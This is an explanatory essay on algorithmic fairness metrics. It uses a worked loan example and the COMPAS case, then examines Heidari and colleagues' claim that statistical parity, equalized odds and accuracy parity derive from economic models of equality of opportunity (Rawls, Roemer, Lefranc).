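# Can equality of opportunity unify the main algorithmic fairness metrics?

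## The fairness metrics and the idea of equality of opportunity

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on machine predictions treat people fairly. Banks use predictions about repayment in granting loans, and courts use predictions about reoffending in setting bail. Much of the field's technical work concerns fairness metrics, which are statistical conditions that compare a model's results across social groups such as races or sexes. Researchers have proposed dozens of these metrics, and a model that satisfies one will often fail another.

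The problem became well known in 2016, when the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The makers of COMPAS defended it by pointing out that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, such disputes rest on often unstated assumptions about what fairness requires.

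Equality of opportunity, an ideal that political philosophers have debated for more than fifty years, may supply the missing moral theory. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018; appeared at a conference in 2019) argues that the main metrics are special cases of that ideal. Judging this claim requires some understanding of the metrics, the ideal, and what "special case" means.

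### A lender and its confusion table

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether each applicant would repay a loan. The true label Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. The prediction Ŷ is 1 when the model predicts repayment, and the lender approves exactly those applicants. The variable Z records whether an applicant belongs to group A or group B, each of which has 100 applicants.

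A confusion table sorts people by what is true of them and by what the model predicted:

| | Group A: approved | Group A: refused | Group B: approved | Group B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 48 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Would default | 8 | 32 | 14 | 56 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 38 | 62 |

In group A, 60 of the 100 would repay, and in group B 30 would. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the base rates. A repayer who gets a loan is a true positive, and a repayer who does not is a false negative. A defaulter who gets a loan is a false positive, and a defaulter who does not is a true negative.

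"Positive" here means the outcome that the applicant wants. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that work on loan default often makes default the positive class, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. COMPAS also made the unwanted outcome the positive class, so its false positives were people harmed by the error, whereas a false positive at this bank is a defaulter who receives a loan.

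The example also assumes more knowledge than a real lender has, since a bank does not normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The standard set-up that Barocas and his co-authors describe treats Y as fixed in advance and unaffected by the lender's decisions. All four metrics below rely on this assumption, though it is often false (a high interest rate can cause a default).

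### Four metrics

Statistical parity holds when each group receives positive predictions at the same rate. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z′) for all groups z and z′.

The lender approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B, so the model fails demographic parity. It also fails a looser version, which requires one group's acceptance rate to be at least four fifths of the other's, because group B's rate is only about 68% of group A's. Some researchers connect this version with the "80 percent rule" in US discrimination law.

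The case for statistical parity is that all groups may have an equal claim to what the lender is handing out. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a decision maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The lender could raise group B's approvals to 56 by picking 18 of the 62 refused applicants at random, and on average fewer than two of those 18 would repay. Second, statistical parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A model that made no mistakes would approve 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, so it would miss parity by a wider margin than the lender's actual model.

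Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds instead. It requires that among people with the same true label, each group has the same chance of a positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = z′) for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires two rates to be equal across groups. The first is the true positive rate, the share of repayers (y = 1) who get a loan, which is 48 out of 60 in group A and 24 out of 30 in group B, or 0.80 in both. The second is the false positive rate, the share of defaulters (y = 0) who get one, which is 8 out of 40 in group A and 14 out of 70 in group B, or 0.20 in both. The model therefore satisfies equalized odds, as would a perfect predictor. Barocas and his co-authors, who call this condition separation, say it appeals because the true label gives a rough sense of merit, so people with the same label have an equal claim to acceptance.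 They also worry that in many real datasets the label itself reflects past injustice.

Accuracy parity requires the model to be wrong equally often in each group. Heidari and colleagues write it with a squared difference:

E[(Ŷ − Y)² | Z = z] = E[(Ŷ − Y)² | Z = z′].

The squared difference is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average (E, the expected value) is the error rate. The model makes 20 mistakes in each group, 12 + 8 in group A and 6 + 14 in group B. It satisfies this metric because its accuracy is 0.80 in both groups.

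Equalized odds does not guarantee accuracy parity, even though the bank example satisfies both. A group's accuracy equals its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the remaining share times the true negative rate. At this bank both rates are 0.80, so the base rate makes no difference. If the model instead caught 90% of repayers and 70% of defaulters in each group, equalized odds would still hold, but accuracy would be 82% in group A and 76% in group B. Accuracy parity does not guarantee equalized odds either. ProPublica found that COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but the kinds of mistakes differed between the two groups.

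For predictive value parity the conditioning goes in the opposite direction. Among people with the same prediction, each group must have the same chance of a positive true label:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = z) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = z′) for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1.

Predictive value parity compares rates calculated down the columns of the confusion table, rather than along its rows as equalized odds does. The positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who would repay: 48 out of 56 in group A (0.857) and 24 out of 38 in group B (0.632). The negative predictive value is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted: 32 out of 44 in group A (0.727) and 56 out of 62 in group B (0.903). Both values differ between the groups, so the model does not satisfy predictive value parity. The textbook calls this condition sufficiency, because once the prediction is known, a person's group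 should add nothing to the forecast. When the model outputs a graded score instead of a yes or no, a closely related condition called calibration by group requires, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in every group turn out positive.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 56% | 38% | Statistical parity | Fails |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | Equalized odds | Passes |
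| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | Equalized odds | Passes |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | Accuracy parity | Passes |
| Positive predictive value | 0.857 | 0.632 | Predictive value parity | Fails |
| Negative predictive value | 0.727 | 0.903 | Predictive value parity | Fails |

The two failures suggest opposite remedies. By the standard of statistical parity, the lender is too strict with group B and should approve more of its members. But the lender seems too lenient with group B under predictive value parity, since 37% of that group's approved applicants would default, compared with 14% in group A. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot meet all of these conditions at once, however well it is tuned.

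Each metric also depends only on the joint distribution of Y, Ŷ and Z, which explains why people have turned to moral philosophy for help. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, and they proved that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that have different causes, even when intuitions about their fairness also differ. The loan table, for example, shows that 60 people in one group and 30 in the other would repay, but not why. Employers might pay members of group B less for the same work, or members of group B might more often borrow for risky ventures, and the table would be the same in either case.

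### Three versions of the ideal

Equality of opportunity allows a hierarchy of better and worse positions but rules out a caste system, in which birth fixes who holds them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes a common core, in which people reach positions through a competition that everyone may enter on equal terms, and a long disagreement about what counts as equal terms.

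Formal equality of opportunity, traditionally summed up as "careers open to talents", is the least demanding version of the idea. Anyone may apply for a desirable position, selectors must judge applications on their merits, and the best-qualified applicant gets it. The principle also covers credit, so banks should consider any interested applicant and lend according to the profit they expect. A lottery for loans would violate it, unless the applicants were equally qualified or the bank had no affordable way to tell who was better qualified.

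Even under this modest principle, people can disagree about what counts as a qualification. The encyclopedia describes a law firm that chooses the weaker of two lawyers because that lawyer's wealthy friends will bring in business. If merit is whatever advances the legitimate aims of the enterprise, the firm has done nothing wrong.

Philosopher Bernard Williams's story about warriors, from *The Idea of Equality*, is usually used to illustrate what formal equality leaves out. In the encyclopedia's version, a hereditary warrior class drawn only from wealthy families rules a society. Reformers then open the class to anyone who does well in a test of military prowess. The examiners are fair, so formal equality of opportunity now holds, but still only the children of the rich become warriors, because everyone else is too poorly nourished to develop the skills.

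The reformers could go further and hand out food supplements, fund scholarships to the military academies and send coaches to every village. At some point, the complaint that only the rich have a chance would start to seem unconvincing. Some inequality would remain, since rich parents can pay for private fencing tutors and some families own horses.

John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires removing such advantages completely. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, whatever their social origin. If a rich child and a poor child are equally gifted and equally set on becoming warriors, they should have the same chance of succeeding. Rawls's readers disagree about whether he meant something this strong. Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter, thinks Rawls wanted everyone to have opportunities to develop their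 talents, not equal chances for the equally gifted. Heidari and colleagues use the stronger reading, as does the encyclopedia.

Rawls's principle still allows natural talent to affect people's chances. A strong child of poor parents gets the same chance as a strong child of rich ones, but a frail child has little chance whoever the parents are. Luck egalitarians object that people don't choose to be frail any more than they choose to have poor parents. They consider inequality fair only when it reflects people's choices and not their unchosen circumstances. Rawls, Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen disagreed about what people should be held responsible for, and natural talent remains one of the main points in dispute.

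Suppose members of group B repay less often because they earn less, and they earn less because they went to worse schools. Under the formal principle, the lender does nothing wrong as long as it judges applicants only on their ability to repay. Under Rawls's principle, the unequal schooling is an injustice, but it happened years before anyone applied for a loan. A luck egalitarian would want to know how much of the gap comes from schooling or other circumstances the applicants did not choose, and how much comes from decisions such as taking on reckless debts.

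The economist John Roemer has described such disagreements as being about when the competition starts, whether at birth, at the application, or somewhere between. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, make a related distinction between fair contests, which concern a single decision such as a loan, and fair life chances, which concern a person's prospects over a lifetime. They think computer scientists have focused on contests and almost entirely overlooked life chances.

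A lender can't easily correct for unequal opportunities from earlier in applicants' lives. In *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas and colleagues point out that Rawls's ideal is mainly about the design of basic institutions. Its remedy for unequal schools is to fund the poorer ones, and it has little to do with any particular admissions office. They also consider an intermediate view, that decision makers should judge people as they would have been with fairer opportunities. Taken to its limit, this could mean approving a large loan for someone who cannot repay it. They find the view much easier to accept for university admissions or insurance.

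### A metric with the same name

Anyone who reads the technical literature will meet the phrase "equality of opportunity" in a much narrower sense. Hardt and colleagues were writing after a White House report had called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring. Besides equalized odds they defined a weaker condition, which they named equal opportunity. It keeps only the half about true positive rates:

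P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z′).

In their loan example, people who will repay should have an equal opportunity of getting the loan, and the condition doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who will default. The bank in the example passes because it approves 80% of repayers in each group. It would still pass if it approved 35 of group B's 70 defaulters instead of 14, but it would then fail equalized odds.

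The equal opportunity metric is narrower than the moral ideal because it applies only to people who would already repay. If bad schools have halved the number of such people in group B, true positive rates can still be exactly equal, just as Williams's examiners can be perfectly fair to every well-fed candidate. A follower of Rawls would say that most of the unfairness lies in how people become able to repay, which the metric leaves out. The shared name is therefore no evidence that the metric expresses the ideal, and the connection needs an argument.

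### What "special case" could mean

The claim that a metric is a special case of equality of opportunity can be about formulas, justification or foundations, and a defense of one of these claims can easily look like a defense of another.

The claim that equality of opportunity unifies the metrics is comparatively modest if it is only about formulas. Someone writes the moral theory as a general formula and derives a metric by substituting particular quantities into it, much as setting the axes of an ellipse to the same length turns its equation into that of a circle. Algebra can settle whether this works. But a successful derivation does not show that the metric is fair, because the algebra also allows quantities that make no moral sense.

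A claim about justification adds a moral point, that the theory gives a reason to use the metric, provided that certain premises are true of the case at hand. For the lender and equalized odds, one premise might be that any two applicants who would repay are equally deserving of a loan, whatever their history. Someone who thinks repaying was far harder for members of group B can accept the algebra but reject this premise, and so lacks this reason to use the metric. Heidari and colleagues seem to seek justification in this conditional sense. They argue that each metric rests on a distinct set of moral assumptions and therefore suits some uses and not others, and they decline to recommend any one metric in general.

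The claim about foundations is that equality of opportunity is the reason the metric matters at all. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey of the field for practitioners, comes close to this claim when it describes Rawls's principle as part of a foundation for many of the proposed metrics. The claim is much harder to establish, because there are other reasons to care about the metrics. Hardt and colleagues recommended equalized odds partly because it shifts the burden of poor predictions onto the decision maker, who then has a motive to collect better data. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a form of calibration because he thinks a risk score should carry the same evidential weight for members of every group. Neither argument depends on a view about which inequalities people can be held responsible for. If either is sound, someone who rejected equality of opportunity would still have a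 reason to care about the metric it supports.

Other writers claim less than this. Barocas and colleagues match their versions of equality of opportunity with what they call "rough statistical analogs". For instance, they pair error rate parity with the intermediate view, which holds that decision makers should discount past disadvantage. Such an analogy may help someone choose a metric, but it doesn't show that the metric follows from equality of opportunity.

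Of the three stronger claims, the one about formulas is the natural one to start with, because a proof can settle it. But that claim requires the moral theory to have a formula, and Rawls stated his principle in a sentence of ordinary prose, with no unit for talent or for willingness to use it.

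## How economists turned equality of opportunity into a testable condition

Economists supplied the missing formula by leaving open the moral question of what people are accountable for. They sort everything that affects how a person fares into two categories and let each society decide what belongs in which. Circumstance, written c, covers the factors a person is not accountable for, such as race or parents' income. Effort, written e, is a single number summarizing all the factors the person is accountable for. Effort in this sense need not involve trying. If a society thinks people may fairly profit from natural talent, then talent counts as effort.

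The models also include a policy, which is whatever a government or other planner controls, and a utility, which is the good at stake. In John Roemer's example from *Equality of opportunity: A progress report* (2002), the utility is the wage a person can earn as an adult, the circumstance is the parents' social and economic status, effort is years of schooling, and the policy is how much the state spends on each pupil. Economists call a group of people with the same circumstances a type.

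Two people with the same circumstances and effort can still end up with different wages, so the models describe a person's prospects with a distribution. For a given policy, F(u | c, e) is the share of people with circumstance c and effort e whose utility is u or less.

### Equal prospects for equal effort

Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2009), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, state the condition that Heidari and colleagues later borrowed. Equality of opportunity holds when

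F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e) for all circumstances c and c′, every effort level e and every u.

Suppose a fifth of people from poor families with 12 years of school earn less than $25,000. Then a fifth of people from rich families with 12 years of school must also earn less than $25,000, and the shares earning less than any other amount must match too. Equal average incomes would not be enough, because one group could still face much greater risk than the other.

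The condition concerns distributions because Lefranc and colleagues treat luck as a third factor, separate from circumstance and effort. One job seeker may happen to hear of a better vacancy than another who searched just as hard. The researchers think this kind of luck can be compatible with justice if it doesn't depend on circumstance, for example if good and bad luck in job searches are equally common in every ethnic group. Roemer's model doesn't treat luck separately and requires equal outcomes for people with equal effort.

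It may seem simpler to compare whole groups and ignore effort. Lefranc and colleagues show why that can fail, using two types in which half the people make a low effort and half a high one. Luck then decides between two equally likely outcomes:

| | Low effort | High effort | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second type | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

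The two types have identical outcomes overall, but people who make little effort have better prospects in the second type, while those who make a lot of effort have better prospects in the first.

Heidari and colleagues call this condition Rawlsian, though that label is disputed. Lefranc and colleagues are more cautious. Their condition expresses Rawls's fair equality of opportunity if effort includes talent and ability, and other views if society defines effort differently.

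Heidari and colleagues also add a requirement that the original leaves open. Effort must have an absolute value that is comparable across groups, and neither circumstance nor policy may influence it. This requirement is strict, and years of schooling would fail it wherever poverty pushes children out of school early.

### Measuring effort by rank

Roemer responds to this problem by changing how effort is measured. People are not accountable for their circumstances, which affect how much effort is typical in a group. He argues that nobody should therefore be held accountable for belonging to a group in which effort tends to be low, so a fair judgment of how hard someone tried compares that person only with others of the same type.

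In Roemer's theory, a person's degree of effort is their rank π within their type, the share of the type whose effort is no higher than theirs. In his example, efforts are spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer concludes that someone in the disadvantaged type with that effort tried very hard, and someone in the advantaged type with the same effort did not.

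Heidari and colleagues call the resulting condition luck egalitarian. It has the same form as the Rawlsian one, with rank in place of the absolute level of effort:

F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π) for all circumstances c and c′, every rank π from 0 to 1 and every u.

Their example involves four job applicants. Gender is the circumstance and years of education are the effort.

| Applicant | Gender | Years of education | Place within gender |
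|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Man | 7 | 1st |
| Bob | Man | 5 | 2nd |
| Alice | Woman | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | Woman | 3 | 2nd |

Under the Rawlsian condition, Alice and Bob are equals because each has five years of education, so sexism must not give Bob better prospects than Alice. No one of the other gender has the same amount of education as Ben or Anna, so the condition places no constraint on them.

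Under Roemer's condition, Alice and Ben are equals because each has more education than the other applicant of their gender, and Anna and Bob are equals because each has less. If a higher rank within one's gender brings a better job, as Roemer assumes, Alice should get a better job than Bob, even though both spent five years in education.

The Rawlsian condition requires Alice and Bob to have the same prospects. Roemer's requires the same prospects for Alice and Ben, and for Bob and Anna. An employer can therefore satisfy both conditions only by giving all four applicants the same prospects, so an employer who rewards education at all will violate one of them.

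The choice between the two depends on a claim about people that data cannot settle. Roemer, in a passage quoted by Lefranc and colleagues, supposes that if we could separate people from their circumstances, the propensity to make an effort would have the same distribution in every type. Someone who accepts this has reason to attribute the whole difference between the men's and women's education to circumstance, while someone who thinks people are answerable for choices behind part of the difference will find that using ranks attributes too much to circumstance.

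Suppose a child grows up poor, struggles in a school without enough resources, and comes to dislike education. According to *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013), Cohen would not hold this person responsible for the low wage that follows, while Dworkin presumably would if the person identified with the dislike. Roemer's measure adjusts for a dislike that is common among poor children, but under it, a child is still accountable for disliking school more than other poor children do.

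In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2024), Roemer imagines Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one, who are each at the 60th percentile of income for their type. He counts their efforts as equal because they have the same rank, even if Jack studied for many more hours. But he thinks this use of ranks makes sense only with a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made studying harder.

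Lefranc and colleagues also point out that ranks are properly defined only if no sizable share of a type has exactly the same effort. This matters when effort is measured by a yes-or-no prediction.

### Why Roemer settles for less than equality

Exact equality at every rank is almost never possible. A planner has a limited budget and a few instruments, but there is a separate demand for equality at each of infinitely many ranks. Suppose there are only two ranks and three policies, and that the poor and rich groups are the same size. The incomes, in thousands of dollars, might be:

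| Policy | Low effort: poor / rich | High effort: poor / rich | Average of the lower incomes | Average of all incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / 12 | 18 / 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 14 / 20 | 22 / 30 | 18 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 10 / 30 | 24 / 40 | 17 | 26 |

Policy 1 achieves perfect equality of opportunity but leaves everyone worse off than policy 2 does, which is the "leveling down" objection to strict equality. Roemer instead looks at each rank and tries to make the worse-off group there as well off as possible. Policy 2 is best at the low rank, where it gives the poor group 14, and policy 3 is best at the high rank, where it gives them 24. Because no policy is best at both ranks, he averages the worse-off group's income at each rank and chooses the policy with the highest average, which here is policy 2.

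In general, let v(t, π, φ) be the outcome for people of type t at rank π under policy φ. Roemer's planner chooses φ to maximize

∫₀¹ minₜ v(t, π, φ) dπ.

The minimum gives priority to whichever type does worst at a given rank, and the integral averages over ranks. If the same type does worst at every rank, the formula amounts to maximizing that type's average outcome. A utilitarian would instead maximize the average outcome for everyone and choose policy 3.

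In a health care example from Roemer and Trannoy, a quarter of the population is poor and the rest is rich. Both groups get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis. The health ministry has $3,000 per person to spend and must treat all patients with a given disease alike, whatever their income or way of life. Under Roemer's formula, it spends $686 per cancer case and $13,027 per tuberculosis case. A utilitarian ministry would spend $1,915 and $10,571. Under Roemer's formula, the rich still live longer than poor people of the same rank, but by less than a year.

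Heidari and colleagues mention the max-min approach as an alternative that is faithful to the spirit of equal opportunity, but the definitions they use and the metrics they derive all require equal prospects, however poor, so policy 1 would pass their test and policy 2 would fail it.

Roemer's formula also doesn't specify how much more people should get for higher effort. Policy 2 gives the poor group 14 for low effort and 22 for high effort, but a policy that gave them 4 and 32 would score just as well, provided the rich did no worse than the poor at either rank. Roemer and Trannoy say they have no theory of how effort should be rewarded, and that other values must limit how unequal the rewards may be.

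The economist Marc Fleurbaey developed a different approach with François Maniquet. One of its principles is that if everyone had the same circumstances, society should divide resources equally and then accept the results of people's choices. In its full form, this principle usually conflicts with the requirement that equally responsible people end up equally well off, so Fleurbaey looks for weaker versions that are compatible. In a reply to Roemer, *Equal Opportunity, Reward and Respect for Preferences* (Fleurbaey, 2012), he also raises the concern that such a criterion may be too harsh on people who use their opportunities poorly.

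### Measuring inequality of opportunity

Surveys record incomes and family backgrounds, but rarely effort. Roemer gets around this by further assuming that more effort always leads to a better outcome, and that effort explains every difference in outcome that circumstance and policy do not. A person's income rank within their type is then also their effort rank. Equality of opportunity holds exactly when every type has the same distribution of income, and any gap between types at the same percentile measures inequality of opportunity. A drawback of this method is that it treats good luck as effort.

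Roemer and Trannoy used the method to compare male workers in Denmark and Hungary in 2005, sorted into three types by the education of their more educated parent. The three income distributions appear much closer together in Denmark than in Hungary. Lefranc and colleagues studied France from 1979 to 2000, with the father's occupation as the circumstance. Because strict equality is so hard to satisfy, they also used weaker tests, which a society fails only when every risk-averse person would prefer the prospects of one background to those of another. They found that inequality of opportunity tended to fall over the period.

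Economists do not agree on a single measure. Some use the ex post approach, which compares the outcomes of people who made the same effort. Others use the ex ante approach, which compares the overall value of each type's prospects. In *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity*, Fleurbaey and Peragine show that the two approaches express different ideas.

How much this matters in practice seems to vary. Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021) applied several versions of the theory to South Africa between 2008 and 2017 and found broadly similar results. But Ramos and Van de gaer (2017), in *Is inequality of opportunity robust to the measurement approach?*, compared most European countries and found that the choice between ex ante and ex post measures substantially changed the countries' ranking. Similar results for one country are therefore weak evidence that a ranking of many countries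 would stay much the same under a different method.

These estimates also depend on which circumstances the data include. If a survey omits a circumstance, its effects are counted as effort, so Roemer regards the measured share of inequality due to circumstances as a lower bound. Dividing people into finer types accounts for more circumstances, but each type must contain enough people that its income distribution isn't just due to chance. Sweden's population register is large and detailed enough for over a thousand types, which Roemer calls virtually unique.

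Roemer and the labor economist Julian Betts showed how much a missing circumstance can matter. They used data on American men who were 16 in the late 1960s, when schools spent about $2,500 per pupil a year in 1989 dollars, and calculated how to divide the same budget to equalize opportunities for wages at age 30. With parental education as the only circumstance, schools would have spent $5,360 on each pupil whose parents had the least education and $1,110 on each whose parents had the most. Yet this would hardly have changed racial inequality. Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth would have fallen from 38.1% to 35.3%.

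Betts and Roemer then added race to the circumstances, with two levels of parental education for each race. Spending rose to $8,840 per pupil for black students with less educated parents and $16,260 for those with more educated parents, and fell to $679 for white students with more educated parents. Both calculations used the same wage data, but in the first, if a black man earned less than a white man whose parents had the same level of education, the model counted the gap as a difference in effort.

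## Deriving statistical parity, equalized odds and accuracy parity

To turn the economists' condition into a fairness metric, Heidari and colleagues need a counterpart in machine learning for each of its four ingredients. They propose these, shown here with the bank as the example:

| Economic model | Machine learning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The predictive model | The model that approves or refuses applicants |
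| Circumstance | Morally arbitrary features, Z | Belonging to group A or group B |
| Effort | Effort-based utility, D | What an applicant should receive, judging only by accountability factors |
| Utility | Advantage, U = A − D | What the applicant receives, minus what the applicant should receive |

(The letter A on its own always means actual utility here, and "group A" means the bank's first group.)

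The morally arbitrary features can include zip code as well as race or gender. The remaining features, written W, are those a person is accountable for, such as education and experience for a job. Heidari and colleagues assume that experts and the people affected have already agreed on which features belong in each group.

In Roemer's wage example, effort was years of schooling, something a person did. In this translation, effort becomes D, what the person should get in return. Heidari and colleagues imagine an employer whose model sets salaries at the level it predicts will improve performance. A is the utility an employee gets from that salary, and D is the utility of the salary the employee's education and experience merit. Both run from 0 to 1, so one can be subtracted from the other. Nobody can observe D directly, so someone has to supply a formula for it. For the Rawlsian condition,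 the formula may use W and the true label Y, but not the person's group or the model's output.

### Why equalize advantage?

Heidari and colleagues choose A − D, rather than just what people receive, because they are interested in a model's mistakes. Every real model sometimes gives people more or less than they should get. The target it predicts may be a poor guide to what they should get, someone may misuse the prediction, or the model may do badly on cases it has not seen before. These errors can help or hurt people, and Heidari and colleagues think that people who are alike in everything they are accountable for should have the same prospects of such gains and losses. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, describe this as a concern with the distribution of undeserved utility.

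At the bank, suppose that a loan is worth 1 and a refusal 0, and that applicants should get a loan if and only if they would repay it. Then the four kinds of applicant fare as follows:

| Applicant | A | D | U | Number in group A | Number in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Would repay, refused | 0 | 1 | −1 | 12 | 6 |
| Would default, approved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
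| Would default, refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 56 |

Under a perfect model, everyone's advantage would be 0. This one wrongly denies loans to 18 people and wrongly grants them to 22.

The Rawlsian condition now becomes:

P(U ≤ u | Z = z, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | Z = z′, D = d) for all groups z and z′, every d and every u.

The condition compares people with the same D, so the average advantage can still differ between groups. It is −0.04 in group A and 0.08 in group B. This gap is compatible with the condition because it comes entirely from group B having more defaulters, who can only gain from a mistake.

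### Equalized odds

Proposition 1 in the paper assumes that A = Ŷ and D = Y, as in the table above. Substituting these into the condition gives:

P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | Z = z, Y = y) = P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | Z = z′, Y = y).

Everyone in this comparison has the same true label, so the Y in Ŷ − Y is just the number y, and it can move to the other side of the inequality:

P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | Z = z, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | Z = z′, Y = y).

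The advantage u can be −1, 0 or 1, and y can be 0 or 1, which makes six cases. Four are trivial because Ŷ is never below 0 or above 1. The case y = 1, u = −1 requires the bank to refuse the same share of repayers in each group. The case y = 0, u = 0 requires it to refuse the same share of defaulters in each group. Together, these two requirements are equalized odds. Every step works in reverse, so under these assumptions the Rawlsian condition and equalized odds are equivalent. The bank satisfies equalized odds, so it satisfies the Rawlsian condition.

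A = Ŷ assumes that a loan benefits everyone who gets one equally. D = Y assumes that everyone who would repay should get a loan and nobody who would default should, regardless of why they would repay or default. Heidari and colleagues warn that this second assumption needs careful checking, because true labels can reflect past injustice.

The derivation doesn't need the first assumption in full. That assumption looks false at a bank, since a loan can leave a defaulter worse off than a refusal would. Baumann and colleagues worked out which payoffs lead to which metric when groups must have equal average utility. For equalized odds, approval only has to make some difference to repayers and to defaulters, and the payoffs have to be the same in every group. Defaulters are compared only with other defaulters, so the result holds whether the loan helps or harms them.

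### Statistical parity

Proposition 2 keeps A = Ŷ but makes D the same for everyone. With D = 1, an approved applicant has an advantage of 0 and a refused one an advantage of −1. Restricting the comparison to people with D = 1 leaves nobody out, so that part of the condition disappears:

P(Ŷ − 1 ≤ u | Z = z) = P(Ŷ − 1 ≤ u | Z = z′).

Moving the 1 to the other side of the inequality gives P(Ŷ ≤ u + 1 | Z = z) on the left of the equation and the same expression with z′ on the right. When u = 0, both sides equal 1. When u = −1, the equation requires equal refusal rates, and therefore equal approval rates, which is statistical parity. The bank fails statistical parity, so under these assumptions it also fails the Rawlsian condition.

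The new moral assumption is that every applicant should receive the same decision, whether or not they would repay. If D = 1, everyone should get a loan and every refusal is a loss, while if D = 0, nobody should get one and every approval is a windfall. Both choices lead to statistical parity.

Some goods fit the assumption that everyone has an equal claim to them, though it is hard to defend for bank loans. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give the example of places at public secondary schools. They think parents should be able to send their children to any school in the neighborhood, whatever their background, and note that schools often use lotteries to achieve this.

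Making D constant also removes much of what separates equality of opportunity from equality of outcomes. Equality of opportunity permits inequalities that reflect factors people are accountable for, but no inequality can reflect those factors if everyone has the same D. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that statistical parity can also be understood as equality of outcomes, if the prediction is the outcome.

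The assumption that a loan is equally good for everyone matters much more for statistical parity than for equalized odds, because statistical parity pools repayers and defaulters. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, statistical parity follows if repayers and defaulters benefit equally from approval and both fare equally under refusal.

Suppose instead that borrowers who repay gain 1, borrowers who default lose 1, and applicants who are refused get 0. Group B's average is then 0.10, from 24 gains and 14 losses among 100 people. If the lender reached statistical parity by approving 18 more of its members at random, about 16 of them would default and the group's average would fall to about −0.05, which is lower than if the lender had made the group no loans.

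### Accuracy parity

In Proposition 3, actual utility is the squared error, A = (Ŷ − Y)², and D is 0 for everyone. The advantage is then simply the squared error, and conditioning on D again leaves nobody out:

P((Ŷ − Y)² ≤ u | Z = z) = P((Ŷ − Y)² ≤ u | Z = z′).

At u = 0, this requires the same share of correct predictions in each group, which is accuracy parity. The bank passes.

The moral assumption is strange if we take it literally, because Heidari and colleagues treat higher values of A as better for the person. The 12 repayers in group A who were refused loans therefore gain 1, while the 48 who got them gain nothing. This part is easy to fix by setting A = 1 − (Ŷ − Y)², which makes a correct decision the benefit. The metric stays the same because groups with equal error rates also have equal accuracy.

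A more serious problem remains after the repair, because helpful and harmful errors still count the same. Suppose the lender approves every repayer and 20 defaulters in group A, but refuses every defaulter and 20 of the 30 repayers in group B. It approves 80 people in group A and only 10 in group B, yet its accuracy is 80% in both groups, so it satisfies accuracy parity.

Heidari and colleagues call this the fundamental ethical problem with accuracy parity. In their salary example, the metric doesn't distinguish between someone paid more than they deserve and someone paid less. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, similarly object that the metric treats true negatives and true positives as equally desirable, which is often wrong. They report that it is not commonly used, because it doesn't separate accuracy about successes from accuracy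 about failures.

The assumption is reasonable in some cases. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of choosing whether to offer someone a left-handed or a right-handed product. A mistake in either direction is a nuisance, and the two are probably about equally bad.

### The subtraction makes no difference

All three proofs contain a step in which D moves to the other side of an inequality. The same step works for any choice of A and D. Among people whose effort-based utility is d,

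P(A − d ≤ u | Z = z, D = d) = P(A ≤ u + d | Z = z, D = d).

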